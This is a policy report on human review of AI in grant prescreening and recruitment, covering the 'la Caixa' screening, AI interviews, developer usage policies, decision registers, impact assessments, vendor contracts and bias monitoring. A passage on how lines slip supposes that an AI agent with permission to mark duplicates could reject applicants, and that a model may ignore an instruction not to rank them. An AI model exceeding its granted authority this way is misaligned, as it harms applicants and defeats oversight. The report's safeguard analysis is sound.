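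The programme also tested the system on more than 200 applications from the previous four years. The AI was about as good as the usual reviewers at identifying the proposals that had eventually won funding. However, proposals that those reviewers had left off the shortlist presumably had little chance of winning funding, so if the AI favoured a strong proposal that they had wrongly dropped, the test would have counted this as the AI's mistake. The result may therefore understate how good the AI is, but it can't show that the AI's choices were better where they differed from the reviewers'.

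### When the AI proposes the rejection

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona, uses AI to propose which applications to exclude. Its biomedical research programme receives 500 to 700 proposals a year and funds roughly one in 20. The foundation wanted to spare its outside reviewers the proposals with almost no chance. Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues (2024), in *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals*, explain how the process works:

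- Three language models, trained on past proposals and their review scores, each place a new proposal in a bottom, middle or top class.
- The system flags the proposal only if all three models place it in the bottom class.
- Two people who have served on earlier selection committees look at each flagged proposal.
- If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes to outside reviewers like any other.

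An exclusion therefore needs the same verdict from three models and two people. The foundation tested this process in 2022 without affecting any applicant and has used it in actual selection since 2023. The 2025 figures in the table come from the news article *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged by the AI | Rescued by people | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only |
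| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

The reviewers rescued more than a third of the flagged proposals in both live rounds, so they clearly don't approve whatever the software suggests. It is less clear that they rescue the right ones. In the trial, all the flagged proposals also went through the normal process, so the foundation could see how they did. None of the 30 rescued proposals reached the interview stage, but one that both reviewers would have excluded won a grant.

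The foundation had also mixed in 13 proposals that the AI did not flag. The reviewers would have discarded one of these too, and it also won funding. Both winning projects differed a lot from what usually succeeds in the programme. The models assess similarity to past proposals, so the human check matters most for unusual ideas, but it failed for both of these projects.

Losing one winner is still a small loss. If the programme funded about 30 projects that year, it would have lost around 3% of them, and ordinary peer review probably makes mistakes on that scale too. The live rounds cannot show whether this rate has held, because of the same selective labels problem. The foundation retrains the models every year, which may make the problem worse, because Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect the examples of weak proposals to include those the screening has discarded, even though outside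 reviewers never scored them.

The people doing the check worried that knowing the AI had flagged a proposal would prejudice them, and discussed not being told. The foundation rejected this because reviewers who didn't know would have to assess every proposal in full. It preferred to remind them that wrongly keeping a weak proposal does much less harm than wrongly excluding a good one. Even so, Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge that the check is superficial and that reviewers have an incentive to agree with the AI.

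Some of the reviewers also doubted that the process saved enough work to be worthwhile. In 2025, it excluded 76 proposals. At three outside reviews each, that avoided 228 full reviews, or about 11% of the total, but required 244 short checks. If a check takes a few minutes and a review takes hours, the process does save work, but only a modest amount for a step that ends people's applications.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues' main concern was that excluded applicants could not contest the result when they wrote their article. Under the "la Caixa" Foundation's *2027 Call* (2026), researchers leading a proposal that fails the content check cannot lead one in the next round either, so a wrongly excluded researcher would lose two chances. The call's web page describes this check without mentioning AI, although Carbonell Cortés and colleagues had recommended explaining the system there. In July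 2025, *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025) reported that the algorithm was still in use and that the foundation planned to make it publicly accessible.

The "la Caixa" Foundation doesn't draw the line in the same place for every call. Its guidelines for a separate 2026 call on healthcare research describe no AI screening of proposals. Instead, an AI tool checks the reviewers' reports for errors and inconsistencies, and reviewers may use AI on their comments only for translation or grammar. The foundation gives no reason for the difference in the guidelines, but one may be a lack of suitable data. The screening models need years of similar proposals judged by stable criteria, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues mention that the foundation's innovation programme did not have enough such proposals.

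### AI interviews, human decisions

Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested a different division of work, in which AI gathered the information and people did all the judging. They ran an experiment with a recruitment firm hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment. The researchers randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI or a choice between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications that were assigned to a person or an AI without a choice.

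In Jabarian and Henkel's study, the AI only asked the interview questions. Human recruiters evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire in every group. Jabarian and Henkel reported in the August 2025 version of their paper that AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still employed after 30 days. Of the applicants who could choose, 78% chose the AI.

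The AI changed the outcomes even though it did not make the decisions. Jabarian and Henkel's analysis of the transcripts found that the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring, which may explain the change. A tool can therefore affect who gets the job by giving recruiters more information, which is very different from taking applications away from them.

The experiment compared only human and AI interviewers, so it offers no evidence that AI should choose whom to hire. Thirty days is also a short time to judge a new employee. Either kind of interviewer can also harm an applicant by asking the wrong questions, because the recruiter never hears answers that would have helped the applicant.

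### What do OpenAI and Anthropic require?

An organisation that builds its tool on a commercial model also has to follow the developer's usage policy. OpenAI's policy, as revised in October 2025, prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include employment, education, housing, credit, insurance, migration and essential government services.

Anthropic's policy, as revised in September 2025, treats CV screening and other decisions about employability as high-risk uses. If its models contribute advice, recommendations or subjective decisions that directly affect people, a qualified professional must review the result before it becomes final. The organisation must also disclose that it uses AI. These requirements apply only when the output is consumer-facing. It is debatable whether that includes a ranking that only recruiters see, even though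 the ranking affects rejected applicants.

These policies allow much more than Michigan does. They generally don't forbid scoring applicants, ranking them or proposing rejections, provided the required review takes place. They also don't set a minimum review time or require the reviewer to open the application. An employer might therefore claim to have reviewed a ranking after only glancing at it, which would not satisfy the ICO.

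The policies are also hard for applicants to use because they are terms between the developer and its customer. A developer can cut off a customer that breaks them, but it would first have to find out how the customer handles rejections. Developers revise these terms often, so an employer should check the current version before relying on either summary here.

### Funders that are moving the line

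UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, changed its approach in autumn 2026. It wants to halve its processing time for grant applications by 2031. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reported that applications rose by more than 80% over seven years while the number of grants halved. The average application's chance of success therefore fell by more than 70%.

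In its response, UKRI for now leaves decisions to exclude applicants to its staff rather than AI. It will test letting staff reject some applications before outside reviewers see them, so applicants may lose the full review they used to get. AI-assisted assessment will start with a retrospective trial, which compares what an AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made. Even this trial is a change, because an earlier joint position of British research funders, which Carbonell Cortés and colleagues describe, kept generative AI out of peer review.

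The Estonian Research Council is also testing AI on projects that experts have already evaluated, and even this has met resistance. In ERR News' *Prorector*, Mari Moora, vice rector for research at the University of Tartu, asks how an applicant could challenge a funding decision that AI had influenced. She argues that human experts declare their conflicts of interest and put their reputations at risk, whereas it is hard to establish what an AI's assessment is based on. She also worries that researchers would start writing their applications to suit the algorithm. The council's director replied that the experiment is meant to examine such risks before anyone considers using AI on live applications. She expected the first conclusions before Christmas.

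Trials on past applications are a cautious way to begin because they can't harm current applicants. But like Stanford's test, they mainly measure agreement with earlier decisions, including bad ones.

The Swiss National Science Foundation has used machine learning to match proposals with reviewers and to analyse the reviewers' reports, but not to decide on merit, according to the consultancy Technopolis Group. The matching can still influence the outcome, since whether a proposal is funded can depend on who reviews it.

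### Where the cases agree and conflict

None of these organisations openly lets AI reject an applicant alone, but they agree much less about which outputs count as assistance. Michigan allows the tool to point out a gap but not to eliminate anyone for it, while the "la Caixa" foundation's tool exists to propose eliminations. AAAI-26 withheld scores and recommendations, whereas Stanford's programme produced a complete ranking but showed it to people late. "la Caixa" tells its reviewers the AI's verdict from the start, because their short check depends on it.

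Each line also leaves a different way for the AI to cost an applicant her place:

| Case | The AI's most influential output | How it could still cost someone a place |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | A flagged gap in the required qualifications | The recruiter adopts the gap as her own reason |
| AAAI-26 | A list of weaknesses | It counts against a paper before the authors can respond |
| Stanford Impact Labs | A place in a ranking | It tips the decision on a borderline proposal |
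| "la Caixa" | A proposed exclusion | Both reviewers confirm it after a short look |
| Jabarian and Henkel | The interview itself | The AI never asks about the applicant's best experience |

The number of people available explains some of these choices. Stanford's programme can promise that people will review every proposal because it receives only about 70. AAAI-26 could add an AI review without removing a human one because it had recruited more than 28,000 committee members, more than one for each paper in full review. The "la Caixa" programme uses AI to reduce the work of its roughly 200 outside reviewers, who have several hundred proposals to assess, each needing at least three reviews. An employer with 10,000 applications and a handful of recruiters is worse off than any of them. It could adopt AAAI-26's rule against scores and recommendations, but its recruiters would then have to read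 10,000 AI reviews as well as the applications, and they would probably start rejecting people based on the reviews alone.

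## How does an organisation draw the line and write it down?

An employer with 10,000 applications and a handful of recruiters needs a line that it can afford to keep. It can find one by going through its hiring process and writing a *decision register*, a list of each step, what the AI may produce there, who decides and what record the company keeps. The work has four stages:

1. List every step at which an applicant's position can change.
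2. Write down exactly what the AI produces at that step.
3. Ask what that output could do to an applicant.
4. Assign the step to AI alone, to AI with review, or to a person.

The first stage, listing the steps, is easy to get wrong because some steps don't look like decisions. Software might merge two applications, a recruiter might move someone to "on hold", or the team might stop reading. A company can find such steps by taking 50 rejected applications from last year and tracing where each one stopped. If nobody can explain what happened to some of them, the list is missing a step.

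At the second stage, a description such as "up to 150 words under the headings of the application form, with links" is precise enough for somebody to notice if the tool starts adding recommendations, but "AI-assisted screening" is too vague. The company should check real outputs as well as the vendor's description, because a product may sort applicants by a score that it never displays.

The third stage consists of four questions:

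- Does the output evaluate the person?
- Can anyone advance or fail because of it?
- Does a person see the original application before that happens?
- Would anyone notice an error, and could they still reverse it?

AI can do a step alone, such as acknowledging an application, if the answers to the first two questions are both no. If either answer is yes, AI may contribute only if the answers to the last two questions are both yes. Otherwise a person does the step without AI.

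The answers should describe what recruiters do in their busiest week. In the ICO's case of the red, amber and green scores, the manager had learned in training to review every score but still only glanced at the reds. An employer that answered the third question from its training manual would have got it wrong.

### A register for 10,000 applications

Before filling in the register, the company has to know how much reading it can pay for. Reading the 9,000 applications that pass the eligibility questions takes 750 hours at five minutes each, or just under five weeks for four recruiters. At an assumed £25 an hour, that costs £18,750, or about £190 for each of the 100 people the company hires. Suppose the company decides that this is worth paying. Its register could then look like this:

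| Step | What the tool may produce | Who does the step | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect duplicates | A flag on two applications that seem to come from one person | AI with review | Both applications, and who merged them |
| Ask about eligibility | Nothing; a static rule ends the application after a confirmed "no" | Software alone, as a written exception | The wording of each question, the number of people removed, any corrections |
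| Summarise | Extracts under the form's headings, with links and a list of what the tool did not find | AI with review | The summary, and when a recruiter opened the application |
| Match to criteria | Links to passages that may bear on each criterion, with no verdict | AI with review | The recruiter's own "met" or "not met", with a reason |
| Score | Nothing | A person | The recruiter's marks |
| Rank | Nothing; unread applications appear in random order | A person | The final order, and who settled any ties |
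| Shortlist | Nothing | A person | Who chose, and why |
| Reject | Nothing; software sends the email after a recruiter decides | A person | The recruiter's name, the time and the reason |
| Give feedback | A draft based only on the recruiter's recorded reasons | AI with review | The draft, and the version sent |

Under this register, recruiters still have to open every application, and the AI only helps them find things in it. This saves less time than the vendor probably promised.

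### Which rows will people dispute?

The eligibility row is an exception to the method's own rule. Applicants can fail on their answer without anyone reading their applications, so under the rule a person should handle this step. The company makes an exception because the condition is fixed and the applicant supplies the answer and can correct it. This is justified only if the question is sound. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains which systems in federal departments come under its rules on automated decisions, offers a useful way to limit the exception. Software that applies a clear legal requirement, such as a minimum age in a regulation, is outside those rules. Even simple software can be covered if it applies criteria that people developed using their own experience and judgement.

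By that test, the right to work and any licence the law requires for the job belong in the eligibility row. "At least three years' experience" belongs in the criteria row, because it is the company's opinion about who can do the work. Moving such conditions there means that a recruiter reads more applications, but can also notice an applicant with two and a half years of very good experience.

Matching applications to criteria is disputed for practical and legal reasons. A recruiter can read a missing link, like an empty heading, as a "no", so the register requires her to open the application and then write her own finding. The example company recruits in Britain, but in the EU the matching feature would probably make the tool high-risk, and a summary from the same product could also lose its exemption. A company there could leave the matching to recruiters or accept the high-risk duties.

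People in the company will object most strongly to the empty score and ranking rows, because without a ranking, recruiters spend as long on hopeless applications as on promising ones. But a recruiter who reads an application can't tell whether its fit score should have been 61 or 64, so the fourth question rules the score out. That problem doesn't arise with a score people can check, such as the mark on a multiple-choice test. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, draft guidance written before the 2025 Act, describes an IT company that uses a computer-marked test of this kind. The ICO considers it good practice to give the test some weight alongside a group exercise and an interview, but bad practice to remove half the candidates on the test alone.

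If the company cannot pay for 750 hours of reading, it should write "AI alone" in the rejection row, tell applicants so and provide the legal safeguards. British law generally permits this, and it is more honest than writing "AI with review" when no review will happen. The practice may already be common. The ICO cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and talent professionals said they automated rejections entirely. The company could also limit its intake by drawing lots before reading any applications. The draw would need its own row because it excludes people, even though it doesn't evaluate them.

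Duplicate detection and feedback can both go wrong, even though they look harmless. Two sisters who share an address and a CV template could look like one applicant, and if the software deletes one application as a duplicate, that sister is removed from the process without anyone having rejected her. Feedback drafted from the application can give a reason for rejection that nobody had. Drafting from the recruiter's notes prevents most of this, though the feedback will lack detail if the notes do.

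### A policy that somebody can break

Nobody can tell when a recruiter has broken the rule "AI supports but never replaces human judgement", which is how many organisations would summarise all this. A manager who rejects 8,400 people with one click can say that the ranking supported her judgement, and may believe it. The ICO contacted 37 employers and concluded that 16 were probably making automated decisions about candidates (an earlier section wrongly says that it published no count).

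The example company could write this instead:

> Nobody may reject an application until a named recruiter has opened it in full and recorded a reason in their own words. Nobody may close a vacancy while any application is unread. The only exception to both rules is an application with a confirmed "no" to an eligibility question listed in the decision register. No AI tool may score, rank, recommend or hide applicants, and no recruiter may ask one to. If the recruiters cannot read every application by the deadline, the head of recruitment must extend the deadline. Only the head of recruitment may change these rules, in writing and before the change takes effect.

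A breach of this policy leaves evidence, such as an application with no recorded opening time, a rejection with no name recorded, or a recruiter's chat history containing "list the best 300". The sentence about deadlines matters because recruiters will be most tempted to switch on a ranking when applications have doubled and the vacancy is about to close.

A recruiter could still get around the policy by opening 600 applications in an hour and pasting the same reason into each. A minimum reading time would not help much, because people can leave a file open while they do something else. Anyone who checks the records should at least be able to see such behaviour.

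### The data protection impact assessment

A *data protection impact assessment* is a written analysis of the risks that a planned use of personal data creates for people. The EU and British versions of the GDPR require one before any use that is likely to be high-risk. It must contain at least:

- a description of what the organisation will do with the data, and why;
- an assessment of whether this is necessary and proportionate;
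- an assessment of the risks to people;
- the measures that will reduce those risks.

According to the ICO's draft, employers need an assessment for AI in recruitment whether the tool decides alone or only assists, so calling it "decision support" doesn't remove the requirement. The assessment should name the AI vendors, state what each is responsible for, and show who receives the applicants' data and when. The ICO found that some employers had started without completing a full assessment, and that many of the assessments it reviewed lacked something the law requires.

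Most of the description can come straight from the decision register. The section on necessity takes more thought because the company has to consider less intrusive alternatives. If it wants an automated ranking, the obvious alternative is for people to read the applications, which would take 750 hours. The company should record that figure and explain why it is too much, rather than just call manual review impractical.

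The section on risks should include an estimate of how many people the tool will wrongly exclude. In an ICO example, software that is 99.9% accurate screens 20,000 applications against minimum criteria, and the ICO expects it to eliminate 20 suitable candidates. This assumes that every error is a wrongful exclusion, but the software could also make errors by letting unsuitable candidates through.

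Overall accuracy can also badly mislead when few applicants are suitable for interview. If only 300 of 10,000 are suitable, a tool that rejects everyone is 97% accurate. The company should ask the vendor what share of suitable applicants the tool rejects, and how those applicants were judged suitable.

Measures to reduce risk also need to work for the people affected. In the ICO's example, candidates know the minimum criteria, so those who meet them can recognise a mistake and challenge it. An applicant ranked 4,127th by a tool has no such criteria to check her result against, so a right to appeal will help her less.

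### The record behind an exemption

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a vendor that relies on the AI Act's Article 6(3) exemption for a summarising tool has to write its assessment before putting the tool on the market. The assessment has to consider the tool's intended tasks, context and conditions of use. A useful file would therefore identify the exempt task, explain why the tool does not profile anyone, include sample outputs and state where those outputs may go.

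Article 49 of the *EU AI Act* requires the vendor to register itself and the tool before selling the tool or putting it into service. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in summer 2026, kept that duty but reduced the information vendors must supply, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

An employer probably can't tell from a short database entry whether the exemption fits its own process, so it should ask the vendor for the full assessment and keep a copy with the register. The assessment also can't cover anything the vendor doesn't know about. If the employer later feeds exempt summaries into a ranking tool, the assessment may be accurate about the product but wrong about how the employer uses it.

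Under the amending regulation, employers that use high-risk AI may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. This helps with impact assessments, because without such data it is hard to tell whether a tool disadvantages a particular group. Employers may process the data only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

### What Canada asks of tools that only assist

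The Government of Canada applies its directive for federal departments to systems that give an official a score, a recommendation or a summary, even if the official makes the final decision. The directive covers a tool that summarises a client's information for officials to use in determining eligibility, but not one that only checks whether an applicant has filled in every mandatory field. It also covers pilots whose outputs contribute to decisions about real people, so a Canadian version of the Home Office's asylum pilot would have been covered.

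Before using such a system, a department must complete the questionnaire that the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The percentage score places the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
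| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

If a department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score. Suppose a benefits department's system scores 90 out of 169 for risk, or 53%, which is Level III. If the department earns 62 of the 77 points for reducing risk, just over 80%, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 points, it would stay at Level III.

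A one-point difference in the score could therefore change what the department has to do. The version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in force before June 2025 let a system decide alone at Levels I and II, but required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Level III also required approval from the department's deputy head, and Level IV required approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

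The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the June 2025 amendments strengthened transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials. The amount of human involvement still depends on the system's level. According to the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, outside experts must also review systems at Level II or above.

More worryingly, the Government of Canada tells officials to choose the option with the lowest score if they don't know the answer to a question. That is cautious for questions about protective measures, but on questions about risk, a department can get a lower score by knowing less about its system. An organisation that borrows the questionnaire should reverse that instruction for the risk questions.

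Departments complete the assessment at the start of design and again before using the system, then publish the final version. The second assessment could reveal that scoring was added to a summarising tool during development. But answering 106 questions is a lot of work for a tool that only shortens documents, and some officials will probably rush through it. A private employer could do something similar on a smaller scale by filling in its register before buying a tool and checking the register against the tool's real outputs before the first vacancy opens.

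Public bodies in Britain publish details of their tools using a government template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. They record who is responsible for a tool, how it works, what data it uses and how people are involved in the resulting decisions. A good register would already contain much of this information. Publishing it lets outsiders compare an organisation's description with what applicants experience. Private employers can use the template voluntarily, but few have much reason to publish details of their hiring software.

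### What to tell applicants

The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* expects organisations that make automated decisions to give people information when collecting their data, on request, and when making such a decision. In recruitment, this information should cover how the employer uses the tool to make decisions, how accurate the tool is and what safeguards exist. Employers need not reveal anything that would let candidates game the system.

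Employers have failed to draw this line or write it down clearly in several ways. One employer's policy said that screening "may be automated", without explaining which tool it used or whether the tool made decisions. Others sent candidates to the vendor's privacy policy, which wrongly suggests that the vendor is accountable rather than the employer. Another employer told rejected candidates that they could ask for a person to intervene, but had no way of handling the requests.

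The example company's register avoids automated decisions in the ICO's sense, but the company still has to be open about how it uses applicants' data. It could put this beside the "submit" button:

> A software tool writes a short summary of your application. It can miss things, so a recruiter also opens your full application before deciding. The tool does not score or rank you. If you answer "no" to an eligibility question, your application will end automatically, but you will have seven days to correct a mistake. You can ask us for a copy of the summary.

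The woman with the repair workshop can ask for a copy of her summary and discover that the tool left the workshop out. Once the company has measured the summary's error rate, it should add that to the notice. Every sentence in the notice has to match the register, because an applicant can hold the company to its claim that a recruiter opens her application.

When a recruiter rejects an applicant, the email should say so, give the main reason where possible and name somebody to contact about a factual mistake. If a tool made the decision, the email must also explain that decision and how to contest it or ask for a person to review it. Employers told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely questioned decisions, and the regulator could not explain why. An employer should not take the lack of challenges as evidence that its tool makes few mistakes.

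### What to put in the vendor's contract

A vendor update that adds a "suitability" label to each summary can invalidate the register. The contract should list the permitted outputs and require the vendor to switch off scoring and ranking. It should also require advance notice of any change to the model or its instructions. A record of which features were on, and when, could also matter in court, because Workday's defence in the *Mobley* case relies partly on the argument that each customer has to switch the disputed features on.

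Canada's rules for proprietary software are a good model for testing. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's text from before June 2025 required departments to obtain every released version of the software. The government also kept the right to test systems and bring in outside auditors when an investigation or court case required it. Employers need similar rights, because if they cannot rerun the version that produced a summary, they may be unable to find out why it left out an applicant's best experience.

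The contract must also specify what the vendor may do with applicants' data. According to the ICO's draft, a vendor that uses the data beyond the employer's instructions becomes legally responsible for that use, alone or jointly with the employer. A vendor that only follows instructions must help with the impact assessment. The employer should be able to modify the service or replace it, which is easier if the contract allows the employer to export its records in a usable form.

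The Government of Canada treats better analytical capabilities, a new group of clients or a different service as reasons to reassess an older system, but not security patches or routine maintenance. The example company could do the same, reopening its register if the vendor replaces the language model or if managers start using the graduate tool to hire engineers.

A large public body can insist on terms like these more easily than a small employer, which may have to accept the vendor's standard contract. The small employer can still choose a product with no ranking feature, so it doesn't have to rely on the vendor to keep one switched off.

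## How can an organisation make sure the line holds?

Under the example company's decision register, no tool may score or rank applicants, and a recruiter must open every application. The company could follow both rules on the day the vacancy opens and be breaking them three weeks later without anyone having decided to. To keep to its line, it needs software limits that make breaches difficult and checks that find any that still happen.

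### How lines slip

A recruiter with 200 summaries left to read can turn a summarising tool into a shortlisting tool with one question: "which fifty are best?" Nobody seems to know how often this happens. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* reports no evidence of hiring managers using unapproved tools, but an approved assistant with a free-text box can answer the same question.

A sort order can also turn into a cut-off. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), the Home Office's visa streaming tool was authorised only to sort applications. Foxglove argued that a red rating made caseworkers give more weight to negative evidence, and pointed to the different success rates of red and green applications. Those rates don't prove this, because accurate sorting by risk would also produce a difference.

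Accounts differ on what the borders inspector concluded in 2017. The blog says he reported that the tool "had become" a de facto decision-making tool, whereas Smith Stone Walters' *Visa applicants at risk of 'bias'* (2019) says he feared it "could become" one. Either way, he had warned the Home Office three years before it stopped using the tool. Malhotra's *Visas* (2024), a ministerial answer to Parliament, says the tool did not use AI, so even simple sorting software can raise this concern.

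Vendors also add features to software that employers already use. In October 2025, Hirebridge's *Release Notes* (2025) announced that recruiters could filter applicants by an AI match score. Six weeks later, Hirebridge added automatic rescoring and a field for scoring instructions, with the example "Give extra points for local candidates". In June 2026, HiringThing (2026) announced AI ranking for its applicant tracking system. Bullhorn's *AI and Amplify Release Notes* describe a new option that lets administrators set their own score weightings.

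These updates are made openly, and some of the changes are improvements. Hirebridge's December release also let employers hide details such as gender and university from the AI. But an employer that wrote its register in September 2025 could have found by December that its recruiters had a filter that was missing from the register.

Giving an AI agent a new permission could cause a similar problem. Suppose the company lets its summarising agent change an application's status so the agent can mark duplicates. If "duplicate" and "rejected" are two values of the same field, the agent can also reject applicants. Public examples of this in hiring are hard to find, perhaps because the applicant would see only an ordinary rejection email.

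### Limits built into the tool

A written rule tells a recruiter not to ask for the best fifty, while a built-in limit means that the software cannot give her a list. Six limits cover most of the ways in which the example company's line could slip:

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Output fields for extracts, links and gaps, with none for a score or rank | A shortlist from the summarising tool | A judgement hidden in a text field |
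| No permission to reject | A rejection by the tool's own account | A recruiter rejecting people in bulk |
| Random file order | A ranking through position in the queue | Recruiters stopping before the end |
| The original application beside the summary | A recruiter skipping the original because it takes effort to find | A recruiter reading only the summary |
| A reason written by the reviewer before a case can close | Thousands of rejections with one click | The same reason pasted into every file |
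| Logs of prompts and actions | A breach that leaves no trace | Nobody reading the logs |

The limit on output fields works best if ordinary software enforces it. A language model may not follow an instruction not to rank anyone, and a recruiter may be able to override that instruction with another prompt. Software that accepts only the permitted fields will discard a score even if the model produces one. It can also reject an extract whose words do not appear in the application, which would exclude phrases such as "a strong candidate" unless the applicant wrote them. Some employers in the ICO's study had already disabled functions they did not need.

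The tool should have its own account, with permission only to read applications and write summaries. If it uses a recruiter's login, it can do anything she can, and the log will record its actions under her name. The company should also disable bulk rejection for its staff. SquarePeg, which sells screening software, advertises that recruiters can "use flags and previous rejections to bulk reject". If a previous rejection was wrong, using it this way could lead to more wrongful exclusions.

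The Home Office has a limit of this kind in IPIC, a tool that recommends immigration cases for action such as deportation. The department told the ICO that accepting a recommendation has no effect until staff enter it in the casework system. This prevents the tool from acting alone, but if an official accepts every recommendation, the outcomes will be the same and will only take longer.

Overriding IPIC takes more effort than agreeing with it, a problem Green also described at some American agencies. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained training materials for the tool, says officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Lawyers quoted by the group say officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. The Home Office says it encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate. The example company requires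 a reason for every rejection, so it should require one for every invitation too.

Random order is useful mainly when something goes wrong. If recruiters break the rules and stop at the 600th application, the people they never reach are at least a random cross-section of applicants, not the ones a model ranked lowest.

Logs need to record each prompt, output, model version, file opening and status change, and the account responsible. These records also show how fast each recruiter works, so the company should tell recruiters what it records and why. Otherwise they may suspect that it wants them to read faster, when the logs are meant to do the opposite.

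### What should the company measure?

Review time is the easiest thing to measure, but it can be misread. Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room* mentions a rejection that arrived less than two minutes after the application. This suggests that nobody read the application, although a static rule could have rejected it. A more useful measure is how long each file stayed open. Since an average can hide thousands of rejections that took seconds, the organisation should report the share of rejections where the file was open for less than a set time, such as 30 seconds.

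It should also measure the share of original applications that recruiters opened, separately for invited and rejected applicants. An overall share of 95% would still leave 450 applications unopened, probably all from people who were rejected. Rejecting even one applicant without opening the original application breaches the company's policy, unless the rejection was made under the static rule.

Many organisations will also want to know how often reviewers agree with the AI, but a high agreement rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are checking its recommendations. Suppose a tool makes recommendations on 1,000 applications and gets 50 wrong. One team reads every file and overrules exactly those 50. Another reads nothing and overrules 50 at random. Both agree with the tool 95% of the time, but the second team ends up with about 95 mistakes while the first has none, because the second misses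 nearly all of the tool's errors and wrongly overrules almost as many correct recommendations.

Changes in the agreement rate are more informative. If agreement rises from 85% to 97% over a month and the tool hasn't changed, reviewers may have stopped checking. The ICO criticised an employer for not tracking how often a reviewer offered a job to someone with a red score. If reviewers had never done so after several hundred red scores, that would be a good reason to read some of those files, though the tool could also have been right. The company should not set a target for disagreement, because recruiters could meet it by overruling the tool at random. The Home Office says it has no such targets for IPIC.

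The example company's tool makes no recommendations, so the company can't calculate an agreement rate. But it can count how often recruiters write "not met" when the tool found no passage for a criterion. If the tool found nothing about leadership in 400 applications and recruiters wrote "not met" for all 400, they were probably relying on the tool's result without checking the applications, because at least a few of those applicants will have done something like run a repair workshop.

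### The four-fifths calculation

Selection rates show whether a process disadvantages a group, even if every single decision looks reasonable. The usual American rule of thumb compares each group's rate with that of the most successful group, and treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 80%, as a warning. Suppose the company's 300 interview invitations divide like this:

| Group | Applications read | Invited | Selection rate |
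|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5,000 | 190 | 3.80% |
| Women | 4,000 | 110 | 2.75% |

The ratio is 2.75 ÷ 3.80, or 72%, so the result fails the test. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 times.

When a group is small, one person can change the ratio a great deal. If 200 of the 9,000 applicants say they are disabled and five of them get an interview, their rate is 2.5%, against 3.35% for everyone else. The ratio is 75%, which is also a fail. If a sixth disabled applicant had got one of the 300 places, the ratio would have been 90%. The company should therefore check how many people are behind a ratio before drawing conclusions, and combine several years' figures for small groups.

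A failed test also doesn't identify the cause of the gap, which could be the summaries, the recruiters, the criteria or differences in who applied. The company can narrow this down by comparing how often the tool reports "not found" for men and for women. The comparison might reveal that the model leaves out more about one group, as Gemma did in Rickman's study of care notes. Even if the tool passes the test, individual results can still depend on a person's name, as in Nghiem and colleagues' experiment.

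British law sets no fixed ratio of this kind, and the rule's official standing in the United States is now in doubt. It comes from guidelines that American federal agencies adopted in 1978. On 16 October 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sent the White House a final rule for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its version of the guidelines, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). These parts probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact. Employers could still face disparate-impact claims, because the Civil Rights Act itself creates that liability.

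A separate proposal would end the guidelines' record-keeping duties. This could matter more, because nobody can calculate selection rates without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. In Britain, most of the tools the ICO looked at collected this information through an optional question at the end, and employers used the answers only to monitor bias.

According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, the ICO expects monthly bias reviews, but the ICO's own page lists them only as good practice. A company that recruits once a year would benefit more from weekly checks while the vacancy is open.

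### Planting errors for recruiters to find

Agreement rates are hard to interpret because nobody knows which outputs were wrong. Airports solve a similar problem by planting false threats. A system called threat image projection adds X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to the scans of real passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them, and records whether the security officer notices. The officer gets immediate feedback and then examines the bag again without the false threat. The system measures performance and also shows officers threats more often, which should help because people are worse at spotting things they rarely see.

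Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers' scores predicted the results of covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. About 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as officers missed more than 10% of the images on average. This means that 70% of the variation between scores reflects real differences between officers and the rest is luck.

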